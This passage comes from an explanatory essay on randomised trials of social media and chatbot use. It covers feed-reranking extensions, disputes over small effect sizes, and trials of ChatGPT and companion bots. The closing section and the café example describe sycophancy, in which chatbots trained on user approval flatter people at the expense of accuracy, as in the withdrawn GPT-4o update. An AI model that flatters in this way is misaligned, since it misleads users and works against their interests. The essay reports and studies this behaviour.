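Extensions like these work only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. If a new ranking would improve an outcome by 0.06 SD when applied to everything a person sees, but half of that person's use is on a phone, the measured effect will be only 0.03 SD, assuming it is proportional to exposure. The 2022 toxicity study reduced this problem by recruiting heavy desktop users, who reported doing 61% of their Twitter use and 56% of their Facebook use on a computer. They didn't post more from their phones once the hiding began, so they probably weren't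 switching to the unfiltered app.

**Volunteers.** Few people will install software that records their feed. About 5,600 people started the screening for Piccardi and colleagues' study, and 1,256 finished the experiment. Two thirds of them were Democrats. The team also excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those screened, so the results don't apply to users who see little political content.

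A one-week experiment can't measure effects over years, and nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted after the extension stopped. Stray and colleagues found an effect over several months, but they were still reranking people's feeds at the time of the final survey. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker caution that what was true of Twitter four years ago might not apply to X today.

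**Classifier errors.** Random mistakes by a classifier weaken the treatment, so the experiment underestimates the effect. Systematic mistakes are worse because they change what the experiment tests. The classifier in the 2022 study can give too much weight to swear words, so it may have hidden some friendly swearing. It recognised some insults without swear words, giving "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 0.63. But it read only text, so it could not detect cruel images with harmless captions.

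**An extension can reorder only what the platform sends.** In Stray and colleagues' experiment, that was the top 30 to 50 items, which the platform had already chosen from a much larger set. If its algorithm has left out every calm post about a subject, reordering can't bring one back. Researchers can add posts from elsewhere, as two of these teams did, but they can't find out what the platform's own system would have shown if it had optimised for something else. For the same reason, Milli and colleagues could test users' stated wishes on only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement.

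A feed that learns from its users could complicate an extension experiment by responding to the hidden posts with more or fewer toxic ones. That did not happen in the 2022 study. Counting the posts that the extension hid, what the platforms sent to the treatment group was as toxic on average as what they sent to the control group.

### Using an extension on a chatbot

The same technique could test whether a chatbot's behaviour affects its users, for example whether flattery makes them overconfident. The researchers' extension would hold back each reply on the chatbot's website while a second language model removed any praise. A user who asks about a plan to open a café would still get the cost estimates and the warning about rent, but not the opening line calling the plan brilliant. After a month, the researchers could compare users who saw the edited replies with users who saw the originals,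 measuring how confident they are in their plans and how much money they have put into them.

The second model should also edit the control group's replies, rewording a neutral sentence and leaving the praise in. Otherwise only the treatment group's replies would be slower and partly written by a different model, and either difference could affect people. Random hiding served the same purpose in the mental health experiment. Both groups would still notice a delay, because chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it, while the extension would have to wait for enough text to edit.

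Conversation creates a further problem because the chatbot's server still has the original reply, and the model uses it when writing the next one. If the user asks what the chatbot thinks of the café, it may answer, "As I said, the plan is brilliant." Researchers could avoid this by having the extension add a request for no praise to each of the user's messages. The model's record would then match what the user saw, but the request might also make the model harsher or more cautious, so the researchers would need to check the replies for other differences.

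Recruiting for a chatbot study would probably be harder than for a feed study, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages, while most posts in a feed were written for an audience. People willing to send such conversations to a research server may not be typical users, and those most at risk of manipulation may be the least willing.

An extension also couldn't see or change much of what matters in a chatbot. It can't edit replies in a phone app or a spoken conversation. It normally can't see the company's hidden instructions to the model, or the other replies the model might have given. It could help show that flattery makes users overconfident, but not whether the company's training produced the flattery. And when a chatbot running on the company's servers sends an email or buys something for its user, it may have finished before anything appears in the browser for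 the extension to change.

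## The dispute over how large the effects are

In the deactivation experiments, leaving Instagram improved mood by about 0.04 SD and leaving Facebook improved it by 0.06 to 0.09 SD. Switching on X's algorithm moved political opinions by 0.12 SD. An effect of 0.06 SD means that if one person were picked at random from each group in the Facebook experiment, the one who left Facebook would be in the better mood 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if leaving had no effect.

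How much a shift of 0.12 SD matters depends partly on how evenly the public is split and on which users shift. If opinion on a policy follows a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a shift of that size moves about 5 people in 100 from one side to the other, enough to decide a close vote. On X, though, only people who had been using the chronological feed shifted. They made up a quarter of the sample, so the figure for all users would be nearer 1 in 100.

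### What the yardsticks hide

Allcott and colleagues compare their results with several other differences in emotional state.

| Yardstick | Size | Effect of leaving Facebook (0.060 SD) as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Republicans and Democrats | 0.48 SD | 13% |
| Decline among 18- to 24-year-olds, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 SD | 16% |
| Average psychological intervention | 0.27 SD | 22% |
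| Gap between college graduates and others | 0.09 SD | 67% |
| Dip in the control groups' mood around the 2020 election | 0.07 to 0.09 SD | 67% to 86% |

The same effect looks trivial in the first row and large in the last. The party gap of 0.48 SD makes almost any effect look small, but it is a difference between two groups of volunteers, adjusted for other demographics and measured in September 2020, when a Republican was president. It is not a causal effect, so a person could not expect to gain that much by changing party.

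The figure for psychological interventions comes from a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) of 419 randomised trials. The average effects for the nine types of intervention it covers, such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, range from 0.16 to 0.42 SD. Therapists design these treatments to make people feel better, whereas the people who left Facebook only stopped using one app and spent most of the freed time on others. Getting a fifth of a treatment's benefit from that change could count as a lot.

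The decline among young people is the easiest comparison to misread. It was measured with a different questionnaire, about six negative feelings, over 14 years in which nearly everyone adopted social media, whereas the experiment covers individuals leaving one platform for five weeks. Facebook could therefore have caused more or less than 16% of the decline. Allcott and colleagues warn that the comparison can't show what share of the trend a platform caused.

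Piccardi and colleagues also compared their result with a national trend, likening the 2-degree rise in warmth after a week with fewer hostile posts to three years of change in American polarisation. That implies a trend of about 0.7 degrees a year, so the comparison sounds impressive partly because the trend is slow. It also leaves out the uncertainty, since the confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees corresponds to anything from eleven weeks to nearly six years of the trend.

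More importantly, the extra warmth may have faded within days, whereas a trend lasts. If the effect built up at 2 degrees a week, six months would add about 50 degrees. Stray and colleagues tested different and mostly milder changes for about six months and found that the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. "Three years" fairly describes the size of the effect the next day, but it is a bad guide to what a platform could achieve by keeping the change in place.

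### Whether small effects count at all

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, thinks effects this small shouldn't be called effects. In the *Reason* magazine article *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, Nicastro (2025) reports that Ferguson wants at least 0.21 SD to tell a real psychological effect from statistical noise, and 0.41 SD for an effect that people might begin to notice in their lives. He adds that large datasets make many nonsense relationships statistically significant.

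The first threshold can't be right as a rule about chance, because chance error shrinks as samples grow. Ferguson's warning about large datasets makes more sense as a point about bias. Small biases are everywhere in correlational data, and a large enough sample makes them all statistically significant. Random assignment removes most of them, but not expectation effects, which don't shrink with sample size. Nobody has ruled out that participants' expectations added 0.05 SD, which would account for most of the Facebook result.

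The second threshold applies a standard for one person's improvement to an average over thousands of people. The average psychological intervention has an effect of 0.27 SD, which would also fall below this threshold.

Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?*, a blog post about the same results, offers a less technical objection. Perhaps Facebook and Instagram help people stay in touch and express opinions while causing "a very modest annoyance". According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*, the Happier Lives Institute argues that even 0.09 SD could add up to substantial harm across millions of young people. These positions are compatible, because a harm can be minor for each user and large in total. But a total across a billion users has to include the small benefits as well as the small harms.

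### Pooling the experiments

In 2024, Ferguson published a meta-analysis of 27 experiments. On average, mental health was 0.088 standard deviations better when people used less social media, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the average was "no different from zero" and that this undermined claims that cutting down would help teenagers.

One of his targets was Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who blames social media for much of the decline in young people's mental health. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch responded with a series of posts on After Babel, *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. They also made their case in a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026).

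Ferguson's average is larger than the 0.060 SD that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook. His interval includes zero, but it also includes every deactivation estimate described above and an effect three times as large as the Facebook estimate. His result is too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a small one, so it doesn't contradict theirs.

The average moves a lot with the choice of studies and outcomes. These are the figures that Haidt and Rausch give:

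| What the analysis includes | Average benefit of using less |
|---|---|
| All 27 of Ferguson's studies | 0.088 SD |
| Only those lasting under a week | −0.175 SD |
| Only those lasting over a week | 0.156 SD |
| Only symptoms such as anxiety and depression, from Ferguson's data | 0.22 SD |
| A separate set of 32 randomised trials of cutting down | 0.19 SD (depression), 0.28 SD (anxiety), 0.22 SD (well-being) |

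Haidt and Rausch say that several of the studies Ferguson included didn't test a reduction in use. If so, those studies don't belong in an estimate of the effect of reducing use. After Babel also alleges errors in effect sizes and sample sizes, and its second post argues that the mistakes all push the result towards zero.

Thrul, Devkota and colleagues point out in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* that Ferguson hadn't checked whether the length of the break mattered. Haidt and Rausch think that people who stop for a day or two feel worse because of something like withdrawal. That is a sensible reason to exclude short studies when measuring lasting change. But the exact cutoff could matter, because some of these experiments last exactly a week, and Haidt and Rausch describe the longer group both as "longer than one week" and as "a week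 or longer".

They also argue that broad measures of well-being dilute the effect on depression and anxiety. The 32 trials only partly support this, since well-being improved slightly more than depression did.

In *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"* (2024), Matthew Jané criticised the statistics in the reanalysis and, to some extent, in Ferguson's original. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response* (2024), he accepted some of Haidt and Rausch's points and said he thought social media probably did have an average effect, but he objected to their methods. When their analyst, David Stein, published further subgroup results, Jané called the practices behind them questionable and started his own meta-analysis of anxiety and depression, which he updates as new trials appear (*Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*).

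His worry about subgroups is serious. Three yes-or-no choices, about inclusion, duration and outcome, allow eight different averages from the same studies. Haidt and Rausch give a reason for each choice, but they made the choices after seeing Ferguson's result. Studies of different lengths also differ in other ways, so the contrast between short and long breaks isn't itself a randomised comparison.

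Newer studies suggest that reducing social media use has a benefit, but they don't settle how large it is. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a 2025 meta-analysis of randomised trials, reaches the conclusion in its title and cites an earlier review in which five of seven trials significantly reduced depression. But *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep*, a 2025 trial with young adults who used social media heavily, found no significant improvement in any of these outcomes or in emotional well-being.

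A larger problem is that most of these trials are small. The 32 trials had 5,544 participants in total, an average of about 173 each. A trial of that size, split evenly, needs a difference of about 0.3 SD to reach significance. If journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high. Allcott and colleagues found an average effect of 0.11 SD across seven earlier experiments with breaks of at least a week, nearly twice their own Facebook estimate. Those seven results ranged from 0.02 SD among 151 people to 0.47 SD among 140.

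Some of the gap may be real, because the small trials often test a different change on different people. In one that Haidt and Rausch describe, 220 distressed young Americans either cut social media to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual. Depression and anxiety fell among those who cut down. The better-supported figure for adults who leave a single platform is 0.04 to 0.06 SD, but nobody has as precise an estimate for distressed teenagers who cut down on all social media. CSMaP's planned experiment in 23 countries, with a projected sample of more than 8,000 people, would be larger than all 32 trials combined.

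### Turning an average into cases of depression

Haidt and Rausch argue that 0.22 SD is far from small. They estimate that if young adults cut down for two weeks, the prevalence of clinical depression would fall by about a third. The calculation uses a well-being questionnaire with a mean of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests probable depression:

1. The cutoff is (41 − 51) / 7 = −1.43 SD from the mean, and 7.7% of a bell curve lies below that point.
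2. If everyone's score rises by 0.22 SD, 5.0% remain below the cutoff, a fall of 35%.
3. With the Facebook estimate of 0.06 SD instead, 6.8% remain below it, a fall of 11%.

Even the smaller fall would mean about 80,000 fewer people below the cutoff in a population of 10 million, which is the best argument for taking small average effects seriously.

According to a critique on the blog Replication Index, the estimate of one third assumes that the effect would last beyond two weeks and that college students represent adolescents, and the trials have no placebo for the expectation of feeling better. The calculation also assumes that everyone improves by the same amount, including people who are already depressed.

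### One average, very different harms

An average improvement of 0.06 SD could mean that everyone improves by that much, or that 6% of users improve by a full SD and the rest don't change. It could also mean that 12% improve by a full SD, 6% get worse by a full SD, and the rest don't change. The number of people who score as depressed on the questionnaire above would depend heavily on which users improved.

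| Who improves when they leave | Average effect | Share below the depression cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 7.7% |
| Everyone, by 0.06 SD | 0.06 SD | 6.8% |
| A random 6%, by 1 SD | 0.06 SD | 7.2% |
| 6%, all of them below the cutoff, by 1 SD | 0.06 SD | 2.3% |

In the last case, most of the depressed users would recover if they left the platform, but a study that reported only the average effect would describe it as tiny.

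To tell these cases apart, researchers need to publish the full distribution of scores in each group and the share of people beyond a clinically validated cutoff. That would make the last case easy to identify, but the middle two are harder to separate. If a random 6% of people gained a full standard deviation, the treatment group's scores would be about 3% more spread out, which an experiment as large as the Facebook one could only just detect.

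The spread of scores still doesn't show who changed, so researchers need to measure likely vulnerabilities beforehand, such as depression, loneliness or poor sleep, and commit in advance to comparing those groups. The 2020 Facebook experiment provides some evidence against the extreme case, in which all the benefit went to people who started out in a worse mood than the median. That half would then have improved by 0.12 SD and the other half not at all. An experiment of that size would very probably have detected the gap, but it found no significant difference between the halves. The harm could still be concentrated among people who share some trait that nobody measured.

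Researchers could measure effects that come and go quickly more directly, by switching each person's access to the service on and off many times in random order and estimating a separate effect for each person. This wouldn't work for a change that persists after the switch, as the influence of X's algorithm may.

### When quitting alone is worse than quitting together

Experiments on individuals leave everyone else's behaviour unchanged. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this restriction, at least in principle. In 2023, the researchers asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in three situations, with real money potentially at stake.

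| Situation | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The researchers have also asked the other participating students to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is the usual measure of what a service is worth to its users, and by that measure both platforms look valuable. The third row has the opposite sign. A typical TikTok user would rather have a campus without TikTok, by $24, but would rather use TikTok than be the only one without it, by $55. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse than nobody having it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, because each person has a reason to stay on a platform they would like to see disappear.

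People who didn't use TikTok were even keener to remove it, and 83% of them would have paid something to do so. A deactivation experiment can't measure this harm, because non-users have no account to deactivate. The students put a positive value on the existence of navigation apps, so they weren't just hostile to apps in general.

The study has weaknesses. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students thought the mass Instagram deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening, although those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The prices also reflect how students expected to feel, and the 2018 deactivation experiment suggests people misjudge how much they will miss a platform.

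Many TikTok and Instagram users clearly feel trapped, but whether most do depends on how they are asked. *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports that 60% of TikTok users would pay to remove it from campus for four weeks, but only 33% say they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46% would pay and 57% would prefer a world without it.

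### Whether collective harm can rescue any claim

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, defines the two quantities that the sides in this debate tend to confuse:

- Local effect = average of (mood if only this person quits − mood if nobody quits)
- Global effect = average of (mood if everyone quits − mood if nobody quits)

Ordinary trials come close to measuring the effect of one person quitting while others stay, while Haidt's theory about teenagers concerns something more like the effect of everyone quitting. Felton compares the difference to giving up smoking in a cramped building full of smokers, where the person who quits still breathes everyone else's smoke. Someone who leaves Instagram may still have friends who show them posts, are anxious themselves, or no longer meet in person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other people's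 use lowers everyone's mood by 0.20 SD and a person's own use lowers it by a further 0.06 SD. The trial would correctly find that quitting alone improves mood by 0.06 SD, but getting everyone to quit would improve it by 0.26 SD.

Running a larger trial of the same kind wouldn't help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the example of a power grid in which researchers raise demand at randomly chosen substations. If they choose only a few, the grid compensates and nothing fails, but if they choose enough, the whole grid fails, including the control substations. In both cases, the treated and control substations have the same outcome.

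Sceptics can answer that no trial result could count against the theory that platforms cause harm, because a finding of harm is treated as evidence for it and a finding of no harm is explained by saying the harm must be collective. The argument also doesn't show whether the unmeasured collective effect is harmful or beneficial. For example, people without accounts might hear about emergencies sooner because their friends are online. The 0.20 SD in the example could be zero or have the opposite sign. This is a good answer to anyone who treats collective harm as established because the trials can't exclude it, but it doesn't make the trials evidence against collective harm, since they didn't measure it.

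Felton, who supports the theory, makes it testable by predicting that studies of whole groups, such as schools or circles of friends, should find larger effects per person than studies of individuals. He cites a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani as suggestive support, although only about a third of the other people in each group complied.

Facebook reached whole American college campuses at once in 2004 and 2005, which allows an older test of its collective effects. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that students' mental health fell by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about 40% more than the effect found when individuals left Facebook on their own in 2020. The small difference is evidence against collective effects being many times larger than individual ones, though Facebook then had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later users.

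Haidt and Rausch also point to studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived. But fast internet brings much more than social media, and one American study of the years 2000 to 2008 found that well-being improved, which it attributed mainly to better local economies. A trial in which whole schools quit social media, with most pupils complying, would be more informative. If it also found an effect of 0.06 SD, supporters of the theory would have to argue that the collective harm takes longer to undo than the trial lasted, and specify how long it takes.

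## Randomised trials of chatbot use

Researchers have begun to test chatbots much as they have tested social media, mostly by asking people to talk to one every day for several weeks. Some of these trials found benefits and others found harm. They are hard to compare because they assign different kinds of conversation and give their control groups different tasks.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

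The best-known trial is a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for about five minutes a day for four weeks, and collected over 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal conversations, non-personal ones or a free choice of subject, which made nine groups of about 109 people each. The surveys covered loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

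In the October 2025 revision of the study, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these four outcomes, though small effects remain possible. With about 327 people per mode, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two modes extends about 0.15 SD on each side (1.96 × √(2/327)). Loneliness at the start closely predicted loneliness at the end, so adjusting for it could roughly halve that interval. Even then, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook.

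The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because everyone used it. On average, participants were less lonely after the four weeks than before, and they socialised less. ChatGPT may have caused both changes, but the time of year or taking part in a study could also have caused them.

### How a correlation became an effect

Participants could talk for longer than the researchers asked. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest was just under 28. People who talked for longer tended to end the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever group they were in, and they reported more problematic use. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign anyone to talk for longer, so this is a correlation, like the one between heavy Facebook use and unhappiness.

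Loneliness may lead people to talk to chatbots for longer. Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found that lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship later, and that people who turned to chatbots for companionship were lonelier later. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the trial, which helps but doesn't account for changes during the trial. If someone's relationship ends in the second week, they may both talk to the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier.

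The first version of the study, from March 2025, mixed the two kinds of evidence by comparing the modes while adjusting for how long people had talked. The adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the mode can affect who talks for longer.

Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness, and half the people in each group have a bad month that leaves them lonelier. Everyone in the text group talks for five minutes a day. In the voice group, people having a bad month talk for ten minutes and the rest for five. Among people who talked for five minutes, voice users would be less lonely on average than text users, because half the text users had a bad month and none of these voice users did. Voice users who talked for longer would also be lonelier than those who talked for less time. OpenAI's summary of the trial describes a similar pattern, with voice linked to better well-being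 when people used it briefly and worse well-being when they used it for a long time each day. The real data may have a different explanation, but voice could produce this pattern without affecting anyone's well-being.

Press coverage presented these correlations as effects, some harmful and some beneficial. Fortune (2025) said that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier", and cited the correlation with time spent. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that ChatGPT may ease loneliness, although it mentioned that the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Neither claim rests on a randomised comparison. MIT Media Lab acknowledges in its own summary that the research can't establish whether time spent caused the outcomes. To test this, researchers would have to randomise the time itself, for example by limiting some people to five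 minutes a day and asking others to talk for thirty.

One later result from the same trial does come from comparing the randomly assigned groups. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people assigned to personal conversations, preference for a person fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their subject, preference for a person fell by 5.4% and preference for an AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to non-personal subjects.

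This is decent evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to do so again, but Shi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the differences between groups. They also acknowledge that what people say they prefer may not match what they do. The assigned type of conversation had no significant effect on how much people socialised, so any change in preference did not clearly reduce their contact with others within four weeks.

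### What three million conversations can show

A trial of 981 people provides little evidence about rare kinds of user. If one user in 1,000 became seriously attached to ChatGPT, a sample of that size would include about one such person on average, and would have a 37% chance of including none (0.999⁹⁸¹).

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, could look for such people in OpenAI's own records. Without reading the conversations themselves, they ran automated classifiers on over 3 million of them to detect signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. They also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode over three months and compared them with a random sample of people who used the feature. Each heavy user had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of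 voice messages on at least one day.

Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average across all users would hide this group.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users and could link their answers to how they used ChatGPT. Heavy users' conversations showed more signs of emotional use than those of the random sample, but the two groups gave broadly similar survey answers. Only a minority of each group regarded ChatGPT as a friend, and heavy users were only slightly more likely to do so. A survey alone would therefore have made the groups look more alike than their conversations did. However, the respondents may not have been representative, because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

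Conversation records can also mislead about whether voice leads to more emotional use. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, OpenAI reports that text users' messages showed more emotional signs on average. But in a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The simplest explanation is that people with something emotional to say tend to choose voice, although the two analyses also counted the signs differently.

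The classifiers also measure what people talk about, not whether the conversation harms them. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bereavement will trigger the classifiers whether or not the conversation helps.

### Comparing chatbots with something else

Other researchers have included comparison groups that they did not assign to a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) gave their control group word games. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) let theirs carry on as usual. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) made theirs wait six months for a mental health app. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, the alternatives to a chatbot were texting another student and keeping a journal.

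| Trial | People | What the chatbot group did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Texted with Replika, a companion chatbot, for 10 minutes a day for 21 days | No significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 296 first-semester students | Texted with a supportive chatbot every day for two weeks | Only texting another student reduced loneliness |
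| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | Had at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days | More loneliness and depressive feelings, lower life satisfaction |
| Angelucci and colleagues | 1,964 Mexican women in distress | Had free access to an AI mental health app for up to six months | Mental health better by 0.29 SD |

The Replika trial has a good control condition because both groups had a daily task on a screen, but it was small. If the groups were equal in size, the confidence interval would extend about 0.29 SD on each side of the estimate before any adjustment, so the null result is compatible with effects much larger than those of leaving Facebook.

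Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, and suggest this may be cause for concern. But their measure counted helpful and harmful impacts alike. The researchers also didn't randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so people who expected more from it may have both seen it as more humanlike and reported more impact.

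The French trial offers the strongest evidence of harm from adding personal conversations. It is by far the largest of the four, and the researchers named their main outcomes in advance. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), specifies a planned sample large enough to detect effects as small as 0.06 SD. The treatment group also ate dinner alone more often, which is harder to explain as a change in how people filled in a loneliness scale.

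*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026, in *Fortune*) reports that the treatment group rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. A company that judged its chatbot by how people rated each conversation would therefore have missed the harm. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

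If so, the cause could be the daily instruction to dwell on personal matters, which the control group did not receive, rather than the AI. A third group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would separate the two explanations. The student trial included a journal, but it had fewer than 100 people per group, assuming equal group sizes, which is too few to detect effects as small as those the French trial was designed to detect.

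The student trial helps explain how texting a chatbot can feel good without making people less lonely. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. Its users' negative mood fell, but their loneliness did not. Students were more likely to respond with empathy when texting a person, and the researchers suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it.

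Companion chatbots have also reduced loneliness in experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot made people feel less lonely, by about as much as talking to another person did. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a chatbot instructed to be useless had no such effect, so taking part in the study doesn't by itself explain the result. The benefit appeared again when people had a conversation every day for a week. However, people could feel less lonely just after each conversation and still be lonelier after a month, if the conversations replace some of their time with other people.

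### An app that most people stopped using

The Mexican trial, by Angelucci and colleagues, had a very different purpose. It recruited women who showed signs of anxiety or depression and wanted digital support. The app, Mindsurf, combines a mood diary and guided exercises with a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The company restricts the chatbot to conversations about mental health.

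The benefit of 0.29 SD is close to the 0.27 SD average for psychological interventions that Allcott and colleagues used for comparison. The share of women with severe symptoms fell by up to 27%. Women with the app were also 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month, so the app did not seem to replace human help.

The women achieved this with an average of only 242 minutes of use over six months. In the first week 82% of them used the app, but by the sixth month fewer than 10% did. Anyone judging the app by its engagement would have concluded that it was failing, yet the benefit persisted. After three months, the researchers extended access for some of the women, chosen at random, which raised use by 39% but brought no further benefit.

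The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the chatbot, because everyone with access also had the diary and the exercises. The control group knew they were waiting for the app, so expectations could account for part of the difference. The French and Mexican results are compatible, since one trial asked ordinary adults to add daily personal conversations with any AI they liked, and the other offered structured therapy techniques to people in distress.

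### Paying ChatGPT users to stop

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The one-day group served as the control, a design chosen for the same reasons as in the 2020 Facebook experiment. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' lists of recent ChatGPT conversations, which also showed use on other devices.

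Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.028). People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often (by 0.18 SD). Their emotional state, broader well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

Most of these people had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that AI replaces the small exchanges that come with asking for help, such as getting a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. Participants mentioned turning to people instead of an AI in 7.7% of their answers, and described little or no change in their social lives in 42.3%.

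The main weakness is that 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 74.3% of the control group. One likely reason is that the 14-day group could earn $80 for complying and the control group only $5.71. If everyone who finished in the control group would also have finished in the 14-day group, about 14% of the 14-day group's respondents (11.7 / 85.9) would have dropped out if they had been assigned to the control group.

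To produce the whole effect, those extra respondents would have had to improve by about 0.7 SD (0.099 / 0.136) more than everyone else for unrelated reasons, which is unlikely. But an extra improvement of only about 0.1 SD would have been enough to make a non-significant result look significant. Statistical adjustments for dropout gave similar estimates, though no adjustment can fully account for people who stop answering.

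Among the 442 people who responded two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group and reported using AI much less. But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no significant difference in use. Participants in the 2018 Facebook experiment also seemed to exaggerate how much they had cut down. The 14-day group may have stayed less lonely because they kept up new social habits after returning to ChatGPT, or those who overstated how much they had cut down may also have overstated how much better they felt.

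### Why starting and stopping are different

A trial that assigns people to use a chatbot and one that takes it away from existing users can give opposite results, even if both are perfectly designed. Suppose one person in ten already uses a chatbot and is 0.3 SD less lonely because of it, while the other nine would each become 0.1 SD lonelier if they used one. Researchers who ask a random half of everyone to use it daily will find an average increase in loneliness of 0.09 SD (0.9 × 0.1), because the existing users don't change. Researchers who pay existing users to stop will find that those users become 0.3 SD lonelier.

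People who choose to use a chatbot probably get more out of it than people who have to use one for a study. They can also wait until they have something to discuss, while a participant told to have a personal conversation every day has one regardless. Trials that assign use may therefore miss benefits that regular users get.

The deactivation result goes against this expectation. The participants had chosen ChatGPT and used it every day, yet on average they seem to have been slightly less lonely without it. The French trial's result was in the same direction, but its participants added personal conversations, while the Americans mostly gave up practical help.

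A removal experiment on regular users can also miss harm that has already happened, as it might with X's feed algorithm. Someone who has stopped asking colleagues for help over several years may not start again within two weeks. Among Zhao and colleagues' participants, loneliness fell more for those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.021), but the amount of daily use made no difference. The effects may build up over time, or early adopters may differ from later ones, since nobody randomised when they joined.

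The right trial design therefore depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A school deciding whether to give its pupils a chatbot needs a trial with pupils who don't have one yet. That trial would do little to help someone who has used ChatGPT every day for three years decide whether to stop.

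## Chatbots trained on user approval: sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

People in the French trial rated their AI conversations as pleasant, yet ended the month lonelier than the control group. Companies use ratings like these to train chatbots as well as to judge them, so a model can learn to give replies that people like at the time, whether or not the replies do them any good. One common result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in a randomised test, but it flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

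### How ratings can reward agreement over accuracy

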